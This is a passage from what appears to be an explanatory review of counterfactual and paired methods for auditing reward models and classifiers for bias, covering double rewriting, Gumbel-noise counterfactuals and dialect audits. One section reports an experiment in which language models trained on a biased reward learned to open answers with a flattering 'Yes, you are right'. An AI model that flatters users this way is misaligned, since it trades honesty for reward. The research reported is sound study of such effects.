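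Such training can still reduce unfairness. Veitch and colleagues trained text classifiers with a penalty on violations of one condition or the other, then changed the attribute in the test texts. In one experiment, they used data where the label affected the text and marked common words, such as "the", to carry an irrelevant signal. With the matching penalty, adding or removing the marks changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the mismatched penalty, it changed at least 2.8%, and accuracy fell. In an experiment with real product reviews, the mismatched penalty made a classifier more sensitive to the attribute than it was without any penalty.

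Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the same idea to reward models and state that independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. To test sycophancy, they put "Yes, you are right" at the start of the preferred response in 80% of pairs and of the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained language models on the resulting rewards and counted the test prompts for which all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase. With an ordinary reward model, this happened for 93% of prompts. A penalty that made scores independent of the phrase reduced the share to 63%, and a penalty applied separately to preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 20%. This fits the theory, since the researchers had added the phrase more often to preferred responses.

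Wang and colleagues' results on discrimination are more mixed. The average discrimination score across gender, race and age, where lower is better, fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.058 with the overall penalty and 0.084 with the separate penalties. But when prompts only implied gender, the separate penalties raised the gender score from 0.181 to 0.264. These scores measure the behaviour of the trained language models, so they do not show directly how invariant the reward models had become.

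### What the spread of paired differences adds

When an auditor can score both versions of a text, it matters which number they report. Let R₁ and R₀ be a text's grades with the attribute set to 1 and to 0, and let d = R₁ − R₀. If somebody assigns the attribute at random, the texts in the two groups are alike on average, so

E[d] = E[R₁] − E[R₀] = E[R | A = 1] − E[R | A = 0].

The mean of the paired differences therefore estimates the same quantity as the gap between group averages. In the maths and advice example, it would be zero.

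Pairing makes the estimate more precise. Suppose grades have a standard deviation of 10 points across texts, but the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 2. Comparing two groups of 100 texts gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, while comparing 100 pairs gives 0.2. Only the pairs would reliably reveal a one-point penalty.

The spread contains information that group data lack. The variance of the differences is

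Var(d) = σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the grades under each value of the attribute, and ρ is now the correlation between a text's two grades. Group data show σ₀ and σ₁, but only pairs show ρ. With standardised grades, the differences have a standard deviation of 0 when ρ is 1, about 1 when ρ is 0.5, and about 1.4 when ρ is 0. In the example of maths and advice, the standard deviation is 2 although the mean is 0.

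For pass-or-fail decisions, the flip rate reveals effects of the attribute that equal pass rates hide. If 60 of 1,000 texts pass only with the attribute at 0 and another 60 pass only with it at 1, the pass rates are identical but the flip rate is 12%.

Spread in the score differences does not by itself prove unfairness, because some of it may be noise. If a judge samples its answers and its grades for the same text have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, the differences between paired grades will have a standard deviation of about 2, even if the judge ignores the attribute. Scoring the same text twice shows how much of the spread comes from sampling. A deterministic reward model has no sampling noise, but it may react to any change of wording. The auditor can check this by replacing one name with another from the same group. If changing Greg to Brad moves the scores as much as changing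 Greg to Jamal, the spread is probably a reaction to names in general and not to race.

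## How is a counterfactual text made?

A paired test needs a second version of the text. Alvarez and Ruggieri could calculate their loan applicants' counterfactuals from equations, but nobody has such equations for the wording of an essay. Researchers instead swap words, apply grammatical rules, or have a person or a language model rewrite the text. These methods all omit abduction, which is practical mainly when a language model wrote the original.

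### Why abduction is hard for text

In the cover-letter example, subtraction was enough to recover U, but the words of a real letter could have many causes. A stiff opening sentence could come from habit, a template or a friend's advice. The cause matters for the counterfactual because, with a different upbringing, the author might still have had the habit but never have met the friend.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, define the ideal counterfactual answer for a reward model as a draw from

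P( A_{C←c}(U) | A(U) = a )

Here a is the actual answer, U is all the background factors behind it, and C is the attribute being set to c. The formula combines abduction, action and prediction. The paper calls generating such answers intractable and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations.

### Swaps, rules and human editors

Early tests of text classifiers changed single words. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) takes a list of paired identity terms, such as "gay" and "straight", and swaps the terms in each pair wherever they occur. A classifier passes if its outputs for the two versions differ by no more than a set tolerance. The paper presents this as a narrow first step. The method produces no counterfactual for a text that contains none of the listed terms.

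A word swap leaves every other word unchanged, and anyone can repeat it, but the other words may no longer fit. "Nelson Mandela was South Africa's first black president" becomes false if "white" replaces "black", so a grader that lowers the score has made no mistake. The test also covers only texts that contain words on the swap list. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to build a longer list automatically, using numerical representations of words to find suitable pairs. A longer list covers more texts, but it still misses an essay that reveals its author's group only through grammar.

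Rule-based dialect translation can make counterfactual versions of such essays. A program might turn "she is working" into "she working" and "I didn't see anything" into "I didn't see nothing", leaving the argument and the order of the sentences unchanged. People use dialect features more in some settings than in others, so a program that applies its rules wherever the grammar allows may use these features more often than most speakers do. The vocabulary and style remain the original author's. A score difference then measures the grader's reaction to those features at that frequency. This limitation applies to some dialect tests of reward models, which rely on translated text.

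Human editors can repair text that a swap or a rule breaks. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes CEBaB, an earlier collection of restaurant reviews in which annotators edited each review to change one aspect, such as the reviewer's opinion of the ambience. Editing by hand is expensive, and the changes come from an editor imagining a different review rather than from the original author. This seems risky for a protected attribute, since an annotator told to write as a member of some group may produce a stereotype.

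### What a language model changes without being asked

Language models can write counterfactual texts cheaply. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the results. They told it to change one attribute, such as sentiment, and nothing else.

The model often changed other things too, such as spelling mistakes, which it corrected, and formatting, which it tidied. When a response was phrased as a question, the model sometimes answered it instead of rewriting it, until the researchers told it not to. It also sometimes changed too little. One reviewer wrote that a film was the worst they had seen, but that they were being kind and giving it a 2 instead of a 1. The rewrite called it the best film they had seen but kept the rating of 2.

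Some attributes don't apply to some texts. For example, one response was a question about whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size, which has no obvious sentiment. After two rewrites, the question was whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to check for such cases and used only datasets where the attribute made sense throughout.

Unrequested tidying matters because reward models give tidier text higher scores. If a rewrite changes the attribute but also fixes the spelling, and it scores two points more than the original, the auditor can't tell how much of the increase came from each change.

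### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, deals with the problem by rewriting the text a second time. Let w be 1 if a response y to a prompt x has the attribute and 0 if it does not, and let R(x, y) be its score. The quantity they want is the average effect

E[ R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0)) ]

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the same response with and without the attribute, alike in everything else. They compare three ways of estimating it.

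The naive estimator is a group comparison:

(mean score of responses with w = 1) − (mean score of responses with w = 0)

It credits the attribute with every other difference between the two sets of responses.

The single-rewrite estimator compares each response with its rewrite. Write Re(y, w) for the rewrite of y with the attribute set to w. The difference for one response is

R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)), if w = 1
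R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y), if w = 0

and the estimate is the average over all responses. The double-rewrite estimator, which is RATE, replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)), if w = 1
R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)), if w = 0

The original's own score no longer appears.

Suppose a reward model adds 3 points for positive sentiment and takes off 5 for typos, and a positive review with typos scores 60. The language model rewrites the review as negative and also corrects the typos, so the score is 60 − 3 + 5 = 62. The single-rewrite difference is 60 − 62 = −2, which has the wrong sign. When the language model rewrites this version back to positive, still without typos, the score is 65, and the double-rewrite difference is 65 − 62 = 3.

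In general, the method needs two assumptions. Divide the features of a response into the attribute W, features Z that rewriting never touches (such as topic) and features ξ that it may touch (such as spelling). The first assumption is that, after a rewrite, ξ follows the same distribution whichever way the attribute changed. The language model need not correct every typo, but it must be as likely to correct them when making a review positive as when making it negative. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts,

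R = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ)

so a typo costs the same in a positive review as in a negative one.

Take a response with w = 1, and let ξ′ and ξ″ be the touched features after the first and second rewrites. The expected double-rewrite difference is

R₁(x, 1, Z) + E[R₂(x, ξ″)] − R₁(x, 0, Z) − E[R₂(x, ξ′)] = R₁(x, 1, Z) − R₁(x, 0, Z)

The two expectations cancel because ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution. This leaves the effect of the attribute, which the original's typos do not change because they would have added the same amount to both versions. The same argument works for w = 0. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under these assumptions, but they do not claim that real rewriters and reward models always meet them.

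The single-rewrite estimator's errors can cancel out. Typos make the estimated difference too low by 5 for a positive review and too high by 5 for a negative one, so the average is correct if equal numbers of positive and negative reviews have typos. The average is biased if typos are more common in one group.

### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues created such an imbalance on purpose by adding typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, an attribute that should not affect any reward model's score. As they added typos to a larger share of the words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. One review with typos scored −7.6, while its rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite both scored −5.6. The single-rewrite difference was therefore −2.0, and the double-rewrite difference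 was zero.

Another experiment used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of length on its score, which should be about zero. Film reviews were selected so that length and positive sentiment became increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate closely tracked this correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

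Both experiments suit the method, because GPT-4o corrects typos in nearly every rewrite, whatever else it is changing, and the first letter of a review has little to do with its meaning. A third, less artificial experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on the reward model ArmoRM while the researchers made helpful answers increasingly complex (or simple ones unhelpful). The naive estimate grew and the double-rewrite estimate stayed much closer to constant, although nobody knew the true effect in this experiment.

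### How much of length bias is real?

When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, the naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Long answers in the data tend to be better in other ways too, and the naive comparison attributes the whole difference in reward to length. The developers of one model had trained it to remove biases they saw in another model, including a preference for length. By the double-rewrite estimate, it had improved less than the naive comparison suggested, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

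Length may still affect scores, and *One Bias After Another* found signs that it does. But a gap between the average scores of long and short answers is poor evidence of length bias.

Reber and colleagues also print eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer dataset, with ArmoRM's scores for the original and both rewrites. The table gives the differences between those scores, multiplied by 1,000. A positive number means the longer version scored higher.

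| Subject of the answer | Original length | Effect by single rewrite | Effect by double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early shooter games | Short | +38 | +7 |
| Solid-state drives | Short | +40 | +10 |
| Fielding in cricket and baseball | Long | +8 | −7 |
| Wrapping things in foil | Short | +17 | −9 |
| Gravity | Long | +2 | +5 |
| The website Digg | Long | +24 | −3 |
| Industrialisation and communism | Short | +22 | +7 |
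| Bombing a hurricane | Long | +1 | +5 |
| Average | | +19 | +2 |

Length seems to help all eight answers when each is rewritten once, but the average effect almost disappears when each is rewritten twice. The answer about shooter games began as hasty, uncapitalised notes, and about four-fifths of its apparent gain came from changes that remained after the model shortened it again.

### What the average leaves open about one text

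The last column also shows why RATE cannot resolve a complaint about a single text's score. The individual differences range from −9 to +10, with an average of 2. ArmoRM may have scored the longer answer about foil lower because of its length, or because that version happened to be worse in other ways, and one pair of rewrites is not enough to tell which. Errors from uneven rewriting cancel when the auditor averages over many answers, so RATE can support the claim "length raises scores by 2 on average", but not "this answer lost 9 points for being long".

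An auditor could rewrite the foil answer 50 times in each direction and average the results. The derivation above fixes one response and averages over rewrites, so if both assumptions hold, the average would converge on that answer's own effect. But the assumptions then have to hold for that particular answer, and averaging does not remove errors that recur in every rewrite.

Another of Reber and colleagues' examples contains such an error. The model was asked to make an answer about a criminal justice degree negative, and it changed "is able to" to "is unable to". ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. Both estimators attribute the whole drop to sentiment, although the first rewrite also reversed a factual statement. The second rewrite undid the changes to both fact and tone, so the effect of the factual change did not cancel out.

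Dialect could easily cause the same problem. If a language model simplifies arguments when it writes in African American Language and elaborates them in standard English, double rewriting will count the difference as a dialect penalty. Jamal could not use that number in an appeal, and even the average would be wrong.

Rewriting also adds noise to the paired differences, which makes their spread harder to interpret. A useful control is to have the model rewrite each text twice without changing the attribute, just as a name-swap test can include replacing Greg with Brad.

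### Checking the rewrites

One check that needs no human readers is to rewrite the text a second time to change the attribute back. If rewriting changes only the attribute, the second rewrite should restore the original distribution of scores. It did not in Reber and colleagues' data on sentiment. Passing this check would not prove much, however, since the reversal of "able" passes it almost perfectly.

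Edits that have passed a filter do fairly well when people check them. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding spurious features in text classifiers, includes an audit in which one person read 100 edits that a language model had approved. The edit removed the feature in 98 cases and left the correct label unchanged in 94. Most of the failures were subtle shifts of meaning. A 6% failure rate may be acceptable for measuring an average effect, but if a grader's flip rate is also 6%, bad edits alone could account for it.

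People do not always agree on whether an edit is good. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators judged whether edits to scientific papers affected soundness and were plausible and minimal. They disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions. One source of disagreement was that some edits inserted the word "significant", which may or may not be a statistical claim.

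Relying on a language model to check that a rewrite preserves meaning looks risky. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) planted a small change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "all streams" for "some streams", and counted how often four language models wrongly approved the result. When another model had also rephrased the surrounding sentences, the share of wrong approvals rose from 45% to 79% for one checker, from 16% to 78% for another, and from about zero to 23% and 35% for the other two. A checklist reduced the share to 24% for the worst checker and about 1% or less for the rest. Auditors have to check rewritten text, so it seems sensible to ask about each claim separately instead of asking whether the meaning is the same. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which explains reward models by adding or removing features, uses two language models to rate its rewrites from 1 to 10. Using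 two guards against the quirks of a single checker, but one of them also wrote the rewrites.

Rewriting tools built for other purposes can also mislead an auditor. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model revises a text repeatedly until a classifier changes its prediction. On news articles, with one language model, a simple prompt changed the prediction in 16% of cases, and the edited texts had a similarity of 0.86 to the originals. The best version of the new method succeeded in 98% of cases, but similarity fell to 0.47. Repeated revision is reasonable for explaining what would change a prediction. In a fairness test, the auditor must choose the edit before seeing the grade, because a search for an edit that changes the grade will almost always succeed.

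### Texts whose causes are known

Toker and colleagues built a stricter check by generating texts from known equations. In one of their three datasets, the equations link traits of job applicants, such as gender, education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these traits, a persona (hobbies, motives and skills) and a template taken from real statements. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most likely word each time, so the same inputs should produce the same text.

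Abduction then only requires looking up recorded values. The researchers keep the recorded noise terms, persona and template, change one trait, recompute the traits that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the statement again. For example, changing an applicant's gender may also change their education and work experience. The resulting counterfactual includes the consequences of the change and is correct by construction.

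They used the resulting 998 pairs to compare ways of estimating how a trait affects a model's judgement of an applicant. One method instructed a language model to rewrite the statement and let the consequences of the trait change as well. Another searched existing statements for a similar one with the other value of the trait, much as situation testing does. Rewriting had an error score of 0.52 and the best form of matching had 0.35, where 0 is perfect. Matching also ranked the effects of different traits correctly more often.

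Earlier work on the restaurant reviews found the opposite. Human editors wrote the reference versions of those reviews, and Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors. A rewrite can therefore closely match a person's edit and still be a poor guess at what the change would have caused. The comparison somewhat favours matching, because its candidates came from the same generator as the correct answers. Matching would work less well for an auditor with a small or unrepresentative collection of texts.

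### Reusing a language model's sampling noise

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, which makes abduction harder than looking up a persona. It remains possible because the random part has a simple form. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token v in its vocabulary a score ℓ_v, and the probability of v is exp(ℓ_v) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ) over all tokens. One way to draw from these probabilities is to add an independent random number g_v to each score and take the largest total:

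y = argmax_v ( ℓ_v + g_v )

If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, each token wins with exactly the probability the model assigns it. All the randomness is now in the g's, which serve as U.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator while the model writes, so that this noise can be reproduced later. This takes far less memory than storing the noise itself. Suppose a chatbot has written a reference letter for a user called Lakisha. Abduction recovers the noise, action changes the name in the prompt to Emily, and prediction runs the model again with the same noise at each position. An auditor could then have a reward model score both letters.

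*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer the noise from the text if nobody stored it. The procedure repeats the following steps for every position.

1. Run the model on the text so far to get the scores ℓ.
2. Draw a total for the token that actually appeared, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(ℓ).
3. Draw a total for every other token, but only from values below the first total, since those tokens lost.
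4. Subtract the scores from the totals. The remainders are the noise.

Many noise values fit the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts. Positions beyond the end of the original text get newly sampled noise.

Chatzi and colleagues tested stored noise on answers to 2,000 questions. They changed one token in an answer and let the model write the rest again. The new answers stayed closer to the originals with the stored noise than with fresh noise, but they could still differ widely, because small differences in probability accumulate as a text goes on. In one story, a captain called Lyra finds a treasure island and loses everything. When the researchers renamed her Maeve and kept the noise, the story began in the same words but ended with her reunited with a lost love.

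Another experiment used census records invented by Llama 3, keeping 114 fictional people with incomes above zero. Changing a person's sex while keeping the other entries before income gives an attribute-only change. Letting the model also rewrite the entries between sex and income, such as occupation, gives a change with consequences. Under both kinds of change, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The original men and women had identical median incomes, so comparing medians would have missed the effect, although with so few people, comparing the whole distributions might not have.

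### The choice of noise is an assumption

A different kind of noise can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives an example with only two possible outputs. Suppose a model says yes 30% of the time under prompt A and 50% of the time under prompt B, and it has just said yes under prompt A. The counterfactual question is what it would have said under prompt B.

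| Assumption about the noise | Chance of yes under prompt B |
|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, kept the same | 100% |
| Noise that favours yes under one prompt and no under the other | 0% |
| Fresh noise | 50% |

The model's rates of "yes" are 30% and 50% in every row, so no number of test runs can show which row is right. The same problem arose with Silva's correlation ρ between a person's two scores.

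Gumbel noise gives 100% because of counterfactual stability, the property that the chosen token changes only if some other token has become relatively more likely. Chatzi and colleagues find this appealing but say that other choices need study. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel model mainly by citing its long use in research on human decisions. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always makes the observed token more likely in the counterfactual. This seems to bias a fairness test towards finding that little would have changed.

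Reading the sampler's code doesn't settle the matter. A common sampler lists the tokens in a fixed order and picks the one where the running total of probabilities passes a random number. Its counterfactuals therefore depend on the order of the list, and it would be odd for a complaint of discrimination to depend on that order. When Chatzi and colleagues tried this sampler, the new texts were closer to the originals than with fresh noise, but less close than with Gumbel noise.

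Beckers recommends running the model again on the new prompt and treats closeness to the original output as optional, though useful for some purposes. That seems right for an auditor if the complaint is about how a chatbot treats two kinds of user. Repeated runs under each name give both distributions of scores without assuming anything about the noise, although keeping the noise fixed would make the comparison more precise. A claim about how one particular letter would have read depends on the noise model, so the auditor should report whether the answer changes under a different one.

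Stored noise also covers only the model's part in producing the text. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), which applies the method to language models that control other systems, similarly distinguishes the model's own noise, which is known, from the noise in its surroundings, which has to be inferred. In the reference letter example, Lakisha wrote the prompt, and a user with a different background might have asked for something else.

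### A language model as a stand-in for the author

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, apply the idea to human writing, to show students a better version of their own work. They treat a student's essay as if a language model had written it, infer the noise that would have made the model produce those words, change the target mark in the prompt, and generate the essay again. A setting called β multiplies the noise, so a higher β keeps the new essay closer to the old one.

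On summaries by school pupils, one method achieved an agreement of 0.67 between the intended mark and the mark the new version received, where 1 is perfect agreement. Prompting with examples reached 0.33. Replacing selected words kept the text closer to the original than either of these methods did, but agreement was only 0.10.

An auditor could use the same procedure on Jamal's essay by changing the description of the student in the prompt instead of the target mark. The inferred noise would explain why a language model might have written the essay, not why Jamal did, so the procedure would only resemble full abduction. The new version would reflect what the model has learned about how white students write. The auditor would also have to choose β, which resembles choosing how much of the cover-letter author's luck to keep. McNichols and colleagues can tune β to what teachers find useful,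 but the auditor has no such target for an essay that Jamal never wrote.

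## What have paired tests found in reward models?

Some audits of reward models compare texts from different groups, and others compare two versions of one text. Their results differ in the size of the bias and sometimes in its direction, partly because the researchers held different things fixed.

### Abstracts from eight disciplines

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) made a group comparison across eight academic disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science. The researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 2,000 papers in each discipline. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response was the paper's actual abstract. The researchers assumed that experts write equally good abstracts in every discipline, so a fair reward model should give all eight the same average score.

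Song and colleagues tested eight reward models, and none gave every discipline the same average score. For every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines had significantly different averages. To compare models that use different scales, they divided the largest gap between two disciplines by the model's overall average. The result was 9.8% for ArmoRM, 12.5% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and between 40% and 263% for the other six. ArmoRM and Nemotron also ranked highest of the eight on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Song and colleagues concluded that the best reward models tend to be fairer.

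That conclusion is weak, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is usually arbitrary. If the disciplines' average scores run from 0.5 to 1.5 around a mean of 1, the gap is 100% of the mean. Adding 9 to every score changes no ranking but cuts the gap to 10%. One model in the study had a gap of −112%, because its average score was negative. Nemotron was the second fairest by this measure, but the researchers also found that it had the second-largest differences between disciplines relative to the variation within them.

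The gaps are also hard to interpret because each abstract answers a different prompt, and scores under different prompts need not share a scale. For example, adding the same number of points to every answer to a physics prompt would not affect what a language model learns from the scores.

Abstracts from different disciplines also differ in length, jargon and much else. Nemotron's averages correlated at 0.82 or more with those of five other models, and Song and colleagues suspect that similar training data and methods gave these models a shared bias. But the averages would also correlate if abstracts in some disciplines really were clearer. The remaining two models' averages correlated negatively with Nemotron's (−0.74 and −0.26), so the eight models do not all reward the same qualities.

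Song and colleagues did not use pairs because people from different groups ask different questions and seldom mention their group, so swapping a word in a prompt does not represent how they use a chatbot. They also note that such swaps leave out the background variables in Kusner and colleagues' definition. Both points are right, but comparing averages leaves those variables out too. It cannot show whether one economist's abstract lost points for being about economics, and it is hard even to say what that abstract would have been if its author had become a physicist.

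### The same answers in another dialect

Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of examples from RewardBench while keeping the content fixed. They removed examples that involved programming, which left 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then translated the prompts and answers into African American Language, using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. Three speakers of the dialect had judged each grammar rule at least 91.4% accurate. Students who speak it had rated the output of the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

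All 17 reward models ranked the answers less accurately after translation. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was significant for 12 models. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN, but after translation it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

This result directly affects training because it concerns the order of two answers to the same prompt. The 4-point drop in accuracy is a net figure, equal to about 74 additional errors. The drop would be the same if 124 correct rankings became wrong and 50 wrong ones became correct, but the flip rate would then be 9%, more than twice the drop in accuracy.

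Mire and colleagues also compared each answer with its translation. All 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream English, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 still scored mainstream answers higher than answers in the user's dialect, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training on these scores would push a chatbot towards answering in mainstream English, whichever dialect the user writes in.

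It is less clear that users would object to a chatbot replying in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Mire and colleagues think speakers should have a say in how such systems reply. Giving a user's own writing a lower score is easier to condemn than replying in standard English.

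### Why human-written pairs gave a different answer

The preference for mainstream English was much less consistent on 2,365 human-written pairs. Most of these were tweets in African American Language that people had translated into mainstream English. Eleven of the 17 models gave the dialect version the higher score on average, nine of them significantly. The other six still favoured mainstream English. The table shows results for six of the 17 models, again in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that mainstream English scored higher.

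| Reward model | Machine-translated answers | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | +1.03 | +0.08 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | +0.98 | +0.16 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | +0.87 | −0.26 |
| tulu-2-dpo-7b | +0.48 | −0.49 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | +0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +0.44 | +0.34 |

Some of the change probably comes from the set-up. The tweets did not answer any prompt, so the researchers gave the reward models an empty one. Reward models learn to score replies to requests, so it is unclear what their scores mean without a request. Mire and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore rely mainly on the machine-translated data. Tweets also look very different from a chatbot's answers.

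The three strongest preferences for the dialect all came from models trained by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to preference data without a separate reward model. The score of a text y under a prompt x is then

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π is the language model after this training and π_ref is the model before it. With an empty prompt, the score shows only whether the training made the tweet more or less likely to appear out of nowhere, which may have little to do with quality.

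Another possible explanation is the direction of translation. In the machine-translated data, the mainstream text is the original and the dialect text is the translation, while the tweets were written in dialect and translated into mainstream English. A reward model that gives clumsy rewriting lower scores in any dialect would favour mainstream English in the first dataset and African American Language in the second. The low naturalness rating makes this plausible, but translation direction cannot fully explain the results, because six models favoured mainstream English in both datasets.

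An auditor could test this explanation by translating texts into the dialect and back, much as RATE rewrites a text twice, and comparing the two translations. In a better dataset, speakers of African American Language would write both versions of an answer to a real prompt. Mire and colleagues recommend collecting similar data.

In the human-written data, comparing scores across texts can also give the opposite result from comparing them within pairs. Mire and colleagues used a classifier to measure how strongly each text resembled African American Language, then correlated this with the text's score. The model internlm2-20b-reward slightly favoured the dialect version within pairs (−0.05), but gave lower scores to texts with stronger dialect features (a correlation of −0.19). The results conflicted in this way for five of the 17 models. Tweets with more dialect features probably also differ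 from others in topic and tone, which only the paired comparison holds constant.

### A preference that changes with the task

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models on 1,200 problems, each in a mainstream version and one in African American Language. Only the problem changed dialect. The answer was the correct solution in both cases, so the quantity of interest for problem i is

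Δr = r(mainstream problem, answer) − r(dialect problem, answer).

The average difference across all problems was significant for eight of the ten models. Five gave higher scores when the problem was in mainstream English, by up to 0.48 points, and three gave higher scores when it was in the dialect, by up to 0.22 points. For the other two, both made by Skywork, the average difference was −0.03 and not significant.

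Even the choice of starting model could reverse which variety of English scored higher. The research institute Ai2 built one reward model on the base version of Llama 8B, and it favoured mainstream English by 0.41 points. Another, built on the version already trained to follow instructions, favoured the dialect by 0.19 points.

Yang then split the results by task.

| Task | Average difference in score | Higher score for | Significant? |
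|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | Mainstream English | Yes |
| Maths | +0.04 | Mainstream English | No |
| Logic | −0.08 | African American Language | Yes |
| Planning | −0.14 | African American Language | Yes |

The average over all tasks and models is only about 0.07 points, so the task averages partly cancel out. Each task average is also small, at no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Yang states that every reward model's preference changes direction with the topic, but the published task averages combine all ten models, and the models' scales differ so much that a few could dominate the result. Separate averages for each model on each task would show whether the claim holds for every model.

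The results by model are a stronger sign that averages hide changes in individual scores. For Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, the average of −0.03 had a t-statistic of −0.31, so the standard error was about 0.1. Multiplying that by the square root of 1,200 gives a standard deviation of roughly 3 points for the individual differences. The same calculation gives about 1.5 points for the other Skywork model without a significant gap. Many individual scores therefore changed by a point or more when the problem changed dialect, even though the average change was close to zero.

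It is unknown how much of this movement is a reaction to dialect, because a reward model may change its score just as much when a problem is rephrased within mainstream English. In another part of the study, Yang tested language models on problems in the dialect and on problems containing random typing errors. Accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points for the dialect and by at most 1.2 for the typing errors and for translations into other languages. Scoring the same misspelled problems with the reward models would have shown whether dialect changes their scores more than typing errors do.

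Yang warns that biases in reward models carry over to the language models they train. This test cannot show this because it scored only the correct answer, and a penalty that applies to every answer to a dialect problem cancels in training. To find a harmful effect, an auditor would also need to score a wrong answer to both versions of the problem and check whether the margin between the right and wrong answers is smaller for the dialect version. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test measures this, though they translated the answers too.

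Yang also compared groups of single words, which the reward models scored as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words and word fragments that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than those that appeared only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang takes this as evidence that the penalties in full problems depend on context rather than on the words themselves. But "Calculate" is a strange answer in any dialect, so comparing "wanna" with "want to" would have been more informative.

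### Did the reversal need a counterfactual?

An auditor who thought to split the data by task would have found the reversal from the average scores, without matching any problem to its counterpart. The same problems appeared in both dialects, so subtracting the average score for dialect algorithms from the average for mainstream algorithms gives exactly the +0.43 in the table.

Parallel texts still made the comparison much more reliable. If speakers of the two dialects had each contributed their own problems, the difference might have reflected harder problems in one group. Matching also made the estimates more precise. For logic, the paired differences give a standard error of about 0.03 points, small enough to detect a difference of −0.08, which an unmatched comparison could easily have missed.

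The pairs can also show which problems gained, which lost, and by how much, but Yang mostly reports averages. A histogram of the 1,200 differences for each model, beside one for rephrasings in the same dialect, would show more about individual unfairness than the task averages do.

### Other groups and other attributes

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) examined nine reward models for differences across nine attributes, including age, gender, religion and location. The first test used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world wrote prompts and rated language models' answers. The researchers calculated how often each reward model ranked two answers in the same order as the participant, then compared these rates between groups. Depending on the model, the largest gap between groups was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion and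 1 to 6 for gender.

The gap for religion is larger than the gap for gender partly because Li and colleagues divided participants into ten religious groups but only three genders. The largest gap among ten groups tends to be bigger by chance than the largest among three, especially if some groups are small. For one reward model, a 10-point gap for religion was not statistically significant. The participants also chose their own prompts, so a model may agree less with one group because its members asked harder or more controversial questions.

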